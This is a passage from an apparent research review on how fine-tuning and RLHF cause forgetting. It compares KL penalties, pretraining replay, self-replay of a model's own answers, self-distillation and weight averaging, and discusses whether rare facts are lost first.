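Strengthening the KL penalty worked much less well than adding pretraining examples. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 100 times its usual value in the smallest model, the reading scores still did not fully recover. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to limit changes on other kinds of text, which the pretraining examples cover.

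None of the four tests requires a model to recall an obscure fact. The result shows that rehearsal prevents some of the damage from RLHF, but it doesn't show that the damage included lost facts.

Rehearsing web text may also bring back misconceptions found in that text. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the largest model gave true and informative answers 75.2% of the time after RLHF alone and 68.9% with pretraining text added. In the smallest model, the figure fell from 52.4% to 28.5%.

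Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replay can also help a model learn new material. They pretrained small models on web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data improved performance on the new material. Without replay, the models would have needed 1.09 to 1.87 times as much of that material to do equally well.

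Replay helped most when the new material was absent from pretraining. When Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the code into pretraining, replay during the later stage no longer helped. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on Basque, which makes up 0.035% of a large web archive, and replay raised accuracy on a Basque common-sense test by 2%.

This is useful to anyone teaching a model a language with little text online, but it doesn't show that replay protects rare facts the model already knows. It also makes replay harder to use as a test of what causes forgetting, since replay may improve training in ways unrelated to rehearsing old knowledge.

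### Replaying the model's own answers

Fine-tuning can severely damage a model's performance without removing much of its knowledge. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, taught new facts to three assistants with about 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each model trained on 9,600 short questions and answers from either technical documents about energy and engineering or recent biomedical articles. Scores then fell by an average of 35 percentage points on four tests that require written answers, covering instruction-following, mathematics, reasoning and code. MMLU scores fell by only 0.4 points on average.

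Shi and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the listed options, so the model didn't have to write anything. On the other tests, its answers became much shorter, with the median response to the instruction-following prompts falling from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter entirely in lowercase urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital. On the reasoning test, the scoring software could not extract an answer from 45% of responses, up from 6%.

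To prevent this, they had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions. During fine-tuning, they penalised the new model for assigning different probabilities to the words of those saved answers. They also tried applying the penalty to other text, and training directly on saved answers without the penalty:

| Text used to hold the model steady | Average fall across five tests (points) | Change in instruction-following (points) |
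|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | −44.9 |
| The new factual answers | 20.6 | −43.3 |
| Text the original model wrote without a prompt | 9.2 | −14.2 |
| A dataset's answers to the general instructions | 7.5 | −7.4 |
| The original model's answers, trained on directly | 3.1 | −4.0 |
| The original model's answers, with the penalty | 2.4 | −2.6 |

The models learned about as many new facts with replay as without it. Replaying a model's own answers worked better than replaying the dataset's answers to the same prompts. This suggests that the model mainly needed to keep its usual way of responding. If it had lost the knowledge needed for the tests, we might expect the dataset's answers to restore that knowledge at least as well.

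The case is less clear for factual knowledge. The general instructions included mathematics and code, so they overlapped with the kinds of task tested. None of the five tests measured open recall of obscure facts the model already knew. In one of the three models, replaying the dataset's answers lowered MMLU scores by 18.2 and 12.3 points in the two domains.

A change in response length could still make rare facts appear to be lost first. Calderon and colleagues found that writing intermediate text before an answer helped Gemini-3-Pro recall rare facts more than popular ones. If fine-tuning teaches a model to answer immediately, the model may therefore lose more correct answers about obscure subjects than about popular ones, even if the training erased no knowledge.

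### Keeping new facts from disturbing old ones

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* directly tests recall of old facts and treats hallucinations caused by fine-tuning as factual forgetting. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know. They then tested it on other well-known facts, such as which country a place is in. Accuracy peaked at about 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

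Their remedy, *self-distillation*, begins with a brief round of training on known facts to teach the question format. The researchers save a copy of the model at that point and use it as a reference for the rest of training:

total loss = loss on the training answers + λ · KL(saved copy's predictions, current model's predictions).

With λ = 1, accuracy on the old facts ended at 91%, and the model still learned 93% of the new ones, compared with 95% in ordinary fine-tuning. Penalizing changes to the parameters worked much less well. Updating only the attention layers also limited forgetting, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model then learned only about 1% of the new facts.

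Self-distillation applies its penalty to the training answers, much like the version of InstructReplay that barely helped. The results may differ because the experiments tested different kinds of damage. The self-distillation experiment tested old facts in the same question formats as the training data, so the penalty could protect them. In InstructReplay, applying the penalty to short factual answers did little to protect tasks such as writing letters or code. The self-distillation penalty was also four times as strong, which could explain part of the difference.

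The main experiments leave out the facts a model holds less securely, but two appendices cover them and offer evidence about which facts a model loses first. The paper uses the same grades as Gekhman and colleagues, based on how consistently the model answers. These are the approximate accuracies in per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Grade | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation | Training on known facts only |
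|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 93 | 80 | 92 | 95 |
| Maybe known | 64 | 43 | 58 | 60 |
| Weakly known | 15–17 | 14 | 13 | 4–5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the model's accuracy by about a third on maybe known facts and about a seventh on highly known ones. Accuracy also fell more on maybe known facts in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and self-distillation again prevented more of the loss on those facts. This is fairly good evidence that learning new facts does more harm to knowledge a model holds less securely. But the paper doesn't report how often the facts appeared in pretraining.

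The weakly known facts are an exception to this pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed their accuracy, while training only on highly known facts cut it by more than two thirds. The researchers suggest that training a model to recall easy facts makes less accessible ones harder to retrieve. Training that shifts more probability to the model's most likely answer could have the same effect.

To find out why new facts disturb old ones, the researchers taught the model facts about invented places, using either realistic names, such as Bergadena, or random codes as names. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points with realistic names and by no more than 4 with codes. With 10,000 facts, forgetting increased steadily as the model's internal representations of the new names became more similar to those of real cities.

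They explain this with a simplified memory model:

P(forgotten) ≈ g(m / (η · √(M · q/d))),

where m is the old fact's margin, η is the learning rate, M is the number of new facts, q is the average squared overlap between the old name and the new ones, and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. The function g decreases, so a larger margin makes forgetting less likely. A hundredfold increase in M makes the disturbance ten times as large. Rare facts might have smaller margins, but they would also need similar or greater overlap with the new material for this to predict that they are lost first. The paper doesn't compare the overlap for famous and obscure subjects.

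Even this evidence doesn't establish that fine-tuning erases facts. The researchers acknowledge that interference may disrupt recall while leaving the knowledge intact, and in other experiments models could again recall old facts without replay.

The losses were also smaller with more ordinary training data. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. Accuracy on well-known facts fell 7.4 percentage points from its peak but only 2.6 points from its starting level, which is about six of the 229 test questions. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 3.1 points above its starting level. Differences this small are weak evidence about forgetting in a typical assistant.

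### Averaging the old and new models

A developer can also try to undo some of the damage after training. Lin and colleagues combined the parameters of a model from before and after RLHF:

averaged parameters = (1 − α) · before + α · after.

Averaging the two models gives the old one at α = 0 and the new one at α = 1. Across different values of α, averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and benchmark scores than nearly all the alternatives tested, including early stopping and several penalties. It also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even though the replay data was up to four times as large as the RLHF data. Averaging the lower layers improved both reward and benchmark performance. The researchers also developed a version that uses a different α for different parts of the model.

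Harmon and colleagues later found that averaging did not reliably reduce forgetting in released models. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lin and colleagues, who judged averaging by benchmark scores in their own RLHF experiments, while Harmon and colleagues counted flips across many kinds of post-training. An averaged model can regain its translation score without regaining the same facts.

Averaging also reveals little about the cause of forgetting, because it shrinks helpful and harmful changes alike. In the earlier toy model, a rare fact with a margin of 1 flips 16% of the time when σ = 1. If the change in a fact's margin is proportional to α, setting α = 0.5 halves the disturbance and lowers the flip rate to about 2%. The rate would fall by the same amount whether the disturbance damaged the stored fact or only the process of recalling it. Real models need not respond in proportion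 to α.

### Which facts to replay

Replaying a random sample of pretraining text mostly protects common facts. Lin and colleagues estimate that their replay data covered about 0.01% of the pretraining data. If a developer samples that share of documents at random, a fact stated in ten documents has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in the sample, while a fact stated in ten thousand has a 63% chance. Random replay could therefore widen the gap between rare and common facts, unless replaying other text protects rare facts indirectly.

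Some evidence supports deliberately choosing popular facts for rehearsal. PopAnchor worked best with popular anchors, although its averages don't show which facts it preserved. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on highly known facts also preserved most of the accuracy on maybe known ones. But accuracy on weakly known facts fell sharply in that experiment, which suggests that rehearsing only the best-known facts could harm the least secure knowledge.

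The evidence for replaying rare facts is more direct. In the gene-term experiment by Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, codes that appeared in the training data went wrong about a tenth as often as the others. But this shows only that rehearsal protected the rehearsed codes, and a developer can't rehearse every obscure fact. Including facts the model doesn't already know is also risky, because learning them can disturb its knowledge of other facts.

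InstructReplay replays the model's own answers, but a model may get most questions about rare facts wrong, as BLOOM did. Replaying its answers to those questions would then mostly train it on mistakes. A developer could check the answers and keep only the correct ones, but would need reliable sources for every subject.

For a general assistant, I would start by replaying the model's own answers to varied instructions, since this takes few resources and prevents a kind of damage that researchers have clearly measured. A developer building a medical assistant could then add checked facts about rare diseases that the base model already knows, and hold others back to test whether the benefit extends beyond the rehearsed facts.
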